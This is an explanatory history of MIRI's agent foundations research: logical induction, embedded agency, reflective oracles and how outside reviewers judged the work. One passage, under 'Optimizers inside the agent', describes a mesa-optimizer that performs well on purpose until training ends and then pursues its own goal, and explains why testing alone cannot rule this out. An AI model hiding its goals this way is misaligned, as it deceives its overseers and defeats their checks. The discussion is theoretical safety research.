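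Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns secrets. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a game in which Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents each time. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. She does better by never showing her card, but whenever she draws a low one she has a reason to show it.

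Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, Alice should do what she would have committed to before the draw. A Bayesian agent can do this by going back to the probabilities it started with. A logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by updating starting probabilities on evidence. If the secret is something the inductor has computed, such as a digit of π, Garrabrant knew of no way for it to choose as though it hadn't done the computation.

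A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, defends the use of conditional expectations. If an agent's expectation about what would happen if it did X differs from its expectation given that it does X, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against the agent. But the post treats a test case called Troll Bridge as a real difficulty, in which agents that use conditional expectations still do silly things.

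### A model smaller than the world

If a Bayesian learner starts by giving a hypothesis the weight w, its total error, measured on a logarithmic scale, exceeds that hypothesis's error by at most log(1/w). If one of the hypotheses is the true description of the world, an assumption statisticians call realizability, the learner's predictions come to match the truth. Emmy can't rely on this assumption, because she can't hold an exact model of a world that contains her.

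Without realizability, the learner still predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but it loses other guarantees. For example, if a coin is fair but the learner considers only the hypotheses that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, its confidence will swing between the two forever. Demski and Garrabrant add that the learner's probabilities may not match the frequencies of events, and that it may get causes wrong.

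A further difficulty arises when the world responds to the model. "Embedded Agency" gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, whose builders will see the map and make sure it is wrong, so no map of the road can be accurate. Players who try to predict each other at rock-paper-scissors are in a similar position. Game theory avoids the paradox by having each player choose at random with equal probabilities, but it stipulates what the players believe and doesn't explain how they could learn it.

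Logical induction contributes most to this part of the survey, because it applies to an agent that knows the laws of physics but can't work out all their consequences. It doesn't explain how an agent should move between a model of tables and chairs and a model of atoms, or what should happen to a goal defined in terms of objects that don't appear in a better theory.

*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes the basic picture. The environment is a computation that can simulate any algorithm, and the agent is one of the algorithms being simulated. The paper measures what the agent can do relative to its world by the length of the shortest program that reproduces the agent's inputs and outputs.

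### Trusting a successor

Emmy may improve herself or build a more capable agent to pursue her goals. She can't check every action of the resulting agent in advance, since an agent she could fully predict would be of little use to her. She has to trust it, much as a driver who plans a route through a new city trusts herself to work out the details later.

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for Emmy to trust a successor. The natural reason to trust it is that it acts only on what it can prove, and whatever it can prove is true. But suppose both use the same axioms, and these include "if P is provable, then P is true" for every statement P. By Löb's theorem, the axioms then prove every statement, including 1 = 2. An agent that trusts its successor without such a reason may instead put a task off forever, since it can always count on its later self to do it.

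The obstacle also arises outside programs that search for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Emmy also has to tell the successor what she wants, and in practice she will give it a measure that only roughly tracks her goal. Under Goodhart's law, such measures tend to fail once someone optimizes them. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will find them less skilled than expected from their height. Harder optimization is more dangerous because it reaches extreme cases where the measure may not track the goal at all.

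The 2020 revision describes a partial remedy by Jessica Taylor, the quantilizer. The designer specifies a probability distribution over actions for which the measure overstates the true value by at most c on average. The agent ranks these actions by the measure and picks at random from the top fraction f. Even if all the error lies in that top fraction, the expected overstatement is at most c/f. If c is 0.1 and the agent picks from the top 10%, the limit is 1. Picking from the top 1% may give better results but raises the limit to 10. Demski and Garrabrant point out that someone still has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c, and that a quantilizer has no particular reason to build successors that are also quantilizers.

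### Optimizers inside the agent

An agent that doesn't know how to solve a problem directly can search through many possible programs for one that does well. If the search is powerful enough, the program it finds may also be searching for ways to achieve some goal. Demski and Garrabrant call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Because the search rejects programs that do badly, the mesa-optimizer's goal has to lead to good results during the search, but it can differ from the goal of the agent that ran the search. Their example is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people, who want many other things and sometimes use contraception.

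A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might do well on purpose until the search ended and then pursue its own goal. The 2020 revision includes an argument that testing alone can't rule this out. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read its code. Among all programs of length L that eventually print a 0, one runs longest before doing so. To be certain that an arbitrary program of that length will never print a 0, an observer would have to watch it for longer than that. As L grows, this time grows faster than any computable function, and so does the average over all programs of length L.

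This is a mathematical fact about arbitrary programs, and it applies to trained AI systems only as far as they resemble arbitrary programs. Demski and Garrabrant say that the problem would be easy if people could examine the code, so the argument supports work on examining what a search has produced at least as much as it supports work on a theory of agents.

### Making the problems exact

Mathematicians have since turned some of this into theorems, most of them about variants of AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies the most direct way to put AIXI into its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts what it will observe and takes its own actions as given. The paper's "joint AIXI" uses Solomonoff's method to predict actions and observations as a single sequence. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail, but hadn't proved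 it.

Wyeth and Hutter show that joint AIXI can fail in an extremely simple world, where the reward on each turn is 1 if the agent has just output a 1, and 0 otherwise. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, which ordinary AIXI learns. This happens because the probabilities that Solomonoff's method gives for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, since some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets joint AIXI learn every deterministic computable world, whatever the actions. It is not known whether this extends to worlds with an element of chance.

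The failure depends on an adversary picking actions to cause it. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and might never produce such a sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent would behave badly. The theorem also concerns only part of the world-model problem. Joint AIXI is uncomputable, so it still can't fit inside the worlds it considers. The theorems don't address how to choose an action, trust a successor or control subsystems.

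A more developed approach uses reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with probability above one half?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers, so always answering "yes" would be wrong, and so would always answering "no". The oracle avoids the contradiction by giving each answer with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle may give either answer.

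With such an oracle, agents can reason about each other without falling into an endless loop of simulations, and each can give the other's true behaviour some probability from the start, a property game theorists call a grain of truth. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, establish this property for a very broad class of games, including games whose rules the players don't know. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future actions. Some of these oracles are limit-computable, as are a logical inductor's limiting prices. Wyeth and Hutter think the approach may be underrated, but they call the agents' unlimited computing power a serious limitation, which leaves it unclear how the agents would treat improvements to themselves.

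Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extend this to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. To have a grain of truth, its list of hypotheses must include universes containing agents that reason with that same list. The paper's solution is a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that averages over all programs able to consult the predictor itself. One of the paper's main theorems is that a consistent predictor of this kind exists.

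These agents treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, so standard game theory recommends defection, even though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent of the new kind expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The agents needn't be told that they are alike. A universe that runs one program twice takes fewer bits to describe than one that runs two unrelated programs of the same length, so agents that prefer simple hypotheses already favour the first.

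This is real progress on modelling other agents, and it gives a definite answer to one disputed question in decision theory. It is less clear whether it deals with the five-and-ten problem. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each does what is best by its own beliefs, but they need further conditions to prove that the agents' beliefs about how similar they are to one another are correct. An agent could therefore keep a false belief about an action it never takes. Agents that use the new predictor must also start with the same probabilities and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. They anticipate their own later learning, but the framework does not address the problems of trusting a more capable successor or of optimizers inside an agent.

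*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies the kind of rule that joint AIXI failed to learn. For example, every second bit of a sequence might repeat the bit before it, while the other bits follow no computable pattern. Solomonoff's original predictor can fail to learn this rule. Kusum proves that the version with a reflective oracle always learns it, and that it also learns partial rules that give only probabilities.

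The proof constructs a rival forecaster that follows the rule wherever it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts elsewhere. This rival is one of the predictor's hypotheses, because its hypotheses include those built from the predictor's own forecasts. The predictor can't do much worse than any of its hypotheses, so the expected sum of d² over all time is at most (K + C) × (ln 2)/2, where d is the distance between a forecast and what the rule allows, K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule, and C is a constant. For a 100-bit rule, the bound is about 35 plus a constant.

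Logical inductors have no comparable limit on their total error. Kusum also proves a stronger form of calibration, the match between forecasts and frequencies, than Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors in general. The comparison is not quite even, because Kusum's predictor receives each result before making its next forecast, while a logical inductor may not receive a proof for a very long time. The predictor also needs an oracle, so it is no closer to fitting inside its world. Since it only predicts, the work makes no progress on the problems of choice, delegation and subsystems.

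## How MIRI and outside researchers judged the work

MIRI and the outside researchers who assessed its work disagreed from the start about how much the proofs about logical inductors help with AI alignment. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but their usefulness for alignment is a matter of judgement, and people on both sides have since changed their minds.

### MIRI's hopes and ratings

When MIRI announced logical induction in September 2016, Soares saw a good chance that it would open up questions in decision theory, game theory and the foundations of mathematics that had long seemed intractable. He was more cautious about alignment, but suggested that it might help an AI system learn what people want by watching what they do. If the system models a person as a perfect reasoner, it may conclude from a blunder in chess that the person wanted to lose. If it modelled the person as a logical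 inductor, which doesn't know all the consequences of its beliefs, it could recognize the blunder as a mistake.

MIRI also rated its yearly progress in each research area, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable". MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* lists these ratings, which Soares and Garrabrant made:

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and agents that model a world containing them | 5 | 5 | 2 |
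| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning about more capable successors | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Logical induction belongs to the first area. The lowest ratings went to error tolerance (designing systems that let people correct them) and value specification (giving systems the right goals). These two areas are most directly connected to alignment, so even by MIRI's own account, it succeeded mainly in the theory of reasoning. The ratings are weak evidence of the size of that success, because Garrabrant was partly grading his own work.

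By 2018 MIRI was explaining the value of the research differently. In a strategy update that year, Soares wrote that the purpose of solving the problems of embedded agency was "deconfusion", by which he meant making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The solutions would not directly show how to build an aligned system. As an example of deconfusion, he wrote that the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but a student today can avoid the confusion by learning concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

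Judging logical induction by this standard, Soares thought it gave a clue about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics, but he called it "an interesting hint" and not a full answer. The update also quotes Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, who said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as mostly inane. One of her examples was the institute's excitement over logical induction, which involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. With the concept in mind, she thought MIRI was aiming straight at the critical problem.

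Outsiders can hardly check whether research meets this standard. Soares acknowledged that, for now, people would have to recognize deconfusion mostly from abstract arguments rather than demonstrations. He compared it to James Clerk Maxwell's equations, which condensed hundreds of pages of Michael Faraday's notes on electricity and magnetism into three lines. But physicists could test Maxwell's equations by experiment, and nobody has proposed a similar test of whether logical induction contributes to alignment.

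### Open Philanthropy's review

The most thorough outside assessment came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker deciding in 2016 how much to give MIRI. It asked for the institute's most noteworthy results of the previous 18 months and received five. Two were the partial results on logical uncertainty from early 2016. The others were an unfinished paper by Vadim Kosoy on approximate prediction, a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on proof software that can reason about itself, and logical induction.

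Two of four technical advisers read each of the first four papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. No external reviewer saw it, so the verdict was mostly about MIRI's other work.

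Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's paper. Its external reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would be crucial to reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

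Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year rather than the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered. Several of its reasons for making the grant had little to do with the quality of the papers. MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem when few others did, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its own assessment. Christiano had thought about the subject for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

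Before the reviews, Soares predicted a lukewarm response, putting the chance of a "good" rating from an external reviewer at 20% for the paper on inductive coherence and 8% for the one on delayed feedback. Afterwards he agreed that neither was especially compelling on its own. He was interested in how the two were related, because attempts to combine them had led to logical induction.

Before the reviews, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had also argued that difficult mathematics was a poor sign of progress. He expected techniques that could work in a safe AI to have very simple cores that reviewers would think they could have come up with themselves.

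MIRI predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, which makes their reviews less informative. Being right about this doesn't count in MIRI's favour either, because bad work would have received the same response.

One adviser raised an objection to the paper on inductive coherence that is harder to dismiss. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably, not what happens after unlimited time. The adviser thought a better model for research was double Q-learning, which corrects a popular training method's tendency to make systems too optimistic. Soares replied that such work was worthwhile but that machine learning researchers were well placed to do it, so MIRI could add more by studying problems they were likely to neglect. His reply explains MIRI's choice of subject but doesn't answer the objection, which applies equally to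 logical induction and its long-run guarantees.

### Who praised logical induction

The published paper soon drew favourable comments online. Yuan was excited by it and hoped that mathematicians would take notice. The stock market investor who writes the *Bayesian Investor Blog* called it a potentially important result. MIRI's October 2016 newsletter also mentioned a discussion on computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized.

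One critic complained that this enthusiasm came from former staff and others already in MIRI's circle. The complaint applies to Yuan if, as the critic believed, Yuan had once worked for MIRI. It applies less well to Aaronson, who was on good terms with the institute but, according to a member of its staff, had never worked with it. Either way, a few favorable blog posts could not replace the external review that logical induction had not received.

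David Corfield, who had written a book chapter on degrees of belief in mathematics, was more critical in the comments under Yuan's post. He thought the theory had little to offer on what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a particular conjecture, which he considered one of the most interesting questions. Such belief often rests on an analogy. For example, Leonhard Euler found the sum of the reciprocals of the square numbers by treating (sin x)/x as though it were a polynomial, long before a theorem justified the step.

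Benson-Tilsen, a coauthor of "Logical Induction", replied that a logical inductor does learn from analogies of a certain kind. Suppose an efficient program can write two lists of hard sentences, one about each of two subjects, and the nth sentences of both lists are usually both true or both false. The prices of the two sentences will then approach each other, except where the inductor has found a way to predict the differences. If mathematicians' creative leaps follow some efficient procedure, a trader can use that procedure too, and the prices will become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' predictions.

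Mike Shulman, another commenter, found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies could take the form of matching lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed. The theorem guarantees that a logical inductor will eventually use such a procedure if one exists, but does not identify the procedure. Yuan suggested that how people use analogies was more a question for cognitive science.

A more independent endorsement came in 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its annual budget. One of its two main reasons was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparably qualified who was as excited about MIRI's technical research. The other was that Open Philanthropy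 had by then funded several other AI safety projects, so a large grant to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions, but it said there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". The review is good evidence that logical induction could impress a strong researcher from outside MIRI. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because Open Philanthropy did not publish the reviewer's name or reasons with the grant.

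### One chance in ten

Dewey had explained the sceptical view earlier in 2017, in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, after spending more than 100 hours trying to write down the case for this research. The most convincing version Dewey found starts from the claim that advanced AI will have a huge impact and that people may at some point lose the ability to intervene. In this argument, designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and even a minor one could be catastrophic, so they should start by working out such an account.

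Dewey accepted much of this, including MIRI's criticisms of AIXI and Solomonoff induction, but he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would give designers the understanding they need. Even if the theory reached maturity and researchers had done little other work on alignment, he gave only about a 20% chance that it would significantly help people build aligned AI.

One reason was that Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The closest examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, and he could report only that two accomplished researchers found AIXI useful for inspiration. His other reason was that few AI researchers supported the work, although some prominent ones supported other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to make AI systems accept correction.

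Dewey knew that good work can lack supporters for social reasons. He thought this had happened to MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant step forward in philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had persuaded him of its quality, and he had no comparable evidence for the rest of MIRI's theory.

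Dewey's estimate fell to about 10% when he took other alignment research into account. He thought the most promising alternative was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and that if this succeeded, MIRI's theory would add little. He still wanted some of the work to continue because other funders were likely to neglect it, and he considered MIRI's size at the time about right.

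Soares, replying in the comments, compared the mistakes that worried him to the decision by the designers of the C programming language in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. That small choice was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares did not expect most serious flaws in an AI design to lead to catastrophe. He thought it more likely that the system wouldn't work, or that its makers would see that it was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

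Soares expected a better understanding of logical uncertainty to help with many problems at once, and explained that MIRI was not studying it to prevent one particular failure. He thought AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already knew. As a precedent, he preferred Bayesian probability, which helps machine learning researchers justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

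That hope is reasonable, but Bayesian probability proved useful by guiding the design of working systems, and Soares had no such example for logical induction. Christiano added in the same discussion that logical inductors have reliability problems similar to those of machine learning, so MIRI would have to solve these problems too or find a different theory of induction. He thought the overlap could at least make some of MIRI's research relevant to ordinary machine learning.

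### Whether a precise theory exists

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic doubt in a 2018 essay, "Realism about rationality". He thought that MIRI's approach relied on rationality being like momentum, which physicists can define exactly. He suspected that rationality was more like fitness, a concept biologists find useful even though no simple formula captures what makes a real organism fit.

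Demski replied that his work didn't depend on there being one true theory of rationality, and that logical induction in particular is about limited reasoners. This is partly right, since a logical inductor is more like a person than a perfect Bayesian is. But its algorithm is extremely slow and its guarantees hold only in the long run, so it is still very different from the untidy reasoning that Ngo had in mind.

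Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of what the theory was for. In a 2022 paper, Issa Rice and David Manheim distinguished four arguments for this kind of research. It might have useful by-products, as basic science often does. It might reduce confusion, as Soares hoped. It might lead to a theory precise enough to specify an aligned system, or to one that helps people predict how advanced systems will behave.

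Dewey and Ngo's doubts apply most strongly to the last two arguments, which require a theory that fits real AI systems closely. Deconfusion requires less precision, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone has achieved it. The argument from by-products is the easiest to support, since logical induction has already been useful to other theorists, though the by-products so far are mostly further theory. For example, Kusum used its results on calibration as a point of comparison in 2026.

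### After MIRI

In its 2018 strategy update, MIRI also announced that it would share less of its research by default. It had begun a second line of work, in which it used software to test ideas and looked for a more transparent alternative to the usual methods of training AI. It did not plan to release the technical details soon. MIRI continued to publish on agent foundations, including "Embedded Agency" that year, but outsiders could no longer judge its research as a whole.

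In 2024 MIRI prioritised policy and public communication, and in June its agent foundations team left to continue independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work producing significant results in time. Their judgement was as much about timing as about the research, but MIRI had justified the programme as preparation for advanced AI, so a theory that arrived too late would not meet its own standard.

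Ngo moved in the opposite direction, writing in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) that he was excited about agent foundations as a way to align AI built from neural networks. He thought MIRI and Christiano had both treated an understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building an aligned system from scratch, and had overlooked that it might also help align a system other people had built without it.

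Ngo's history of the field also describes how Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI trained language models using people's judgements of the models' answers, a method close to the one Dewey had favoured. It worked well enough to become part of ChatGPT, so Dewey was right that such methods would suit the AI systems that came next. But Ngo argues that someone interested only in making AI more capable would have done much the same research. If so, its success doesn't show that it can replace a theory of how these systems reason.

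Ngo agreed with the prediction that AI could become much more capable through deep learning without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought MIRI's work was least likely to help in a situation much like this. Ngo's proposal needs a way to connect the theory to neural networks, and logical induction does not provide one.

Other researchers remain divided. In a comment on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), an earlier essay in Ngo's series, an early contributor to agent foundations calls the field extremely fun but sees little connection with aligning the AI systems that companies are now developing. He says that a paper on cooperation between programs credits him with its main result. Another commenter thinks intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics.

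One reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Isaac Newton or about life before Charles Darwin. Another was that only a few people had tried to find such a theory, while far more effort had gone into deep learning. The examples of Newton and Darwin show that a subject can look hopelessly complicated until someone finds the right theory, but they aren't evidence that agent foundations is close to finding one. Ngo said that he had intuitions about why this research would advance alignment more than capabilities, and that he still had to explain them to people who didn't share them.

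The research has continued outside MIRI. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo reports that an organization called Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations but later withdrew the offer for reasons unrelated to the research. In September 2026, ten years after Yuan hoped that mathematicians would notice logical induction, the mathematician Lionel Levine of Cornell University recommended it as a starting point for research in *Math for AI safety*, which invites other mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine presents it as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty, after discussing programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other. The paper also cites a theory of concepts that Eisenstat wrote in 2025.
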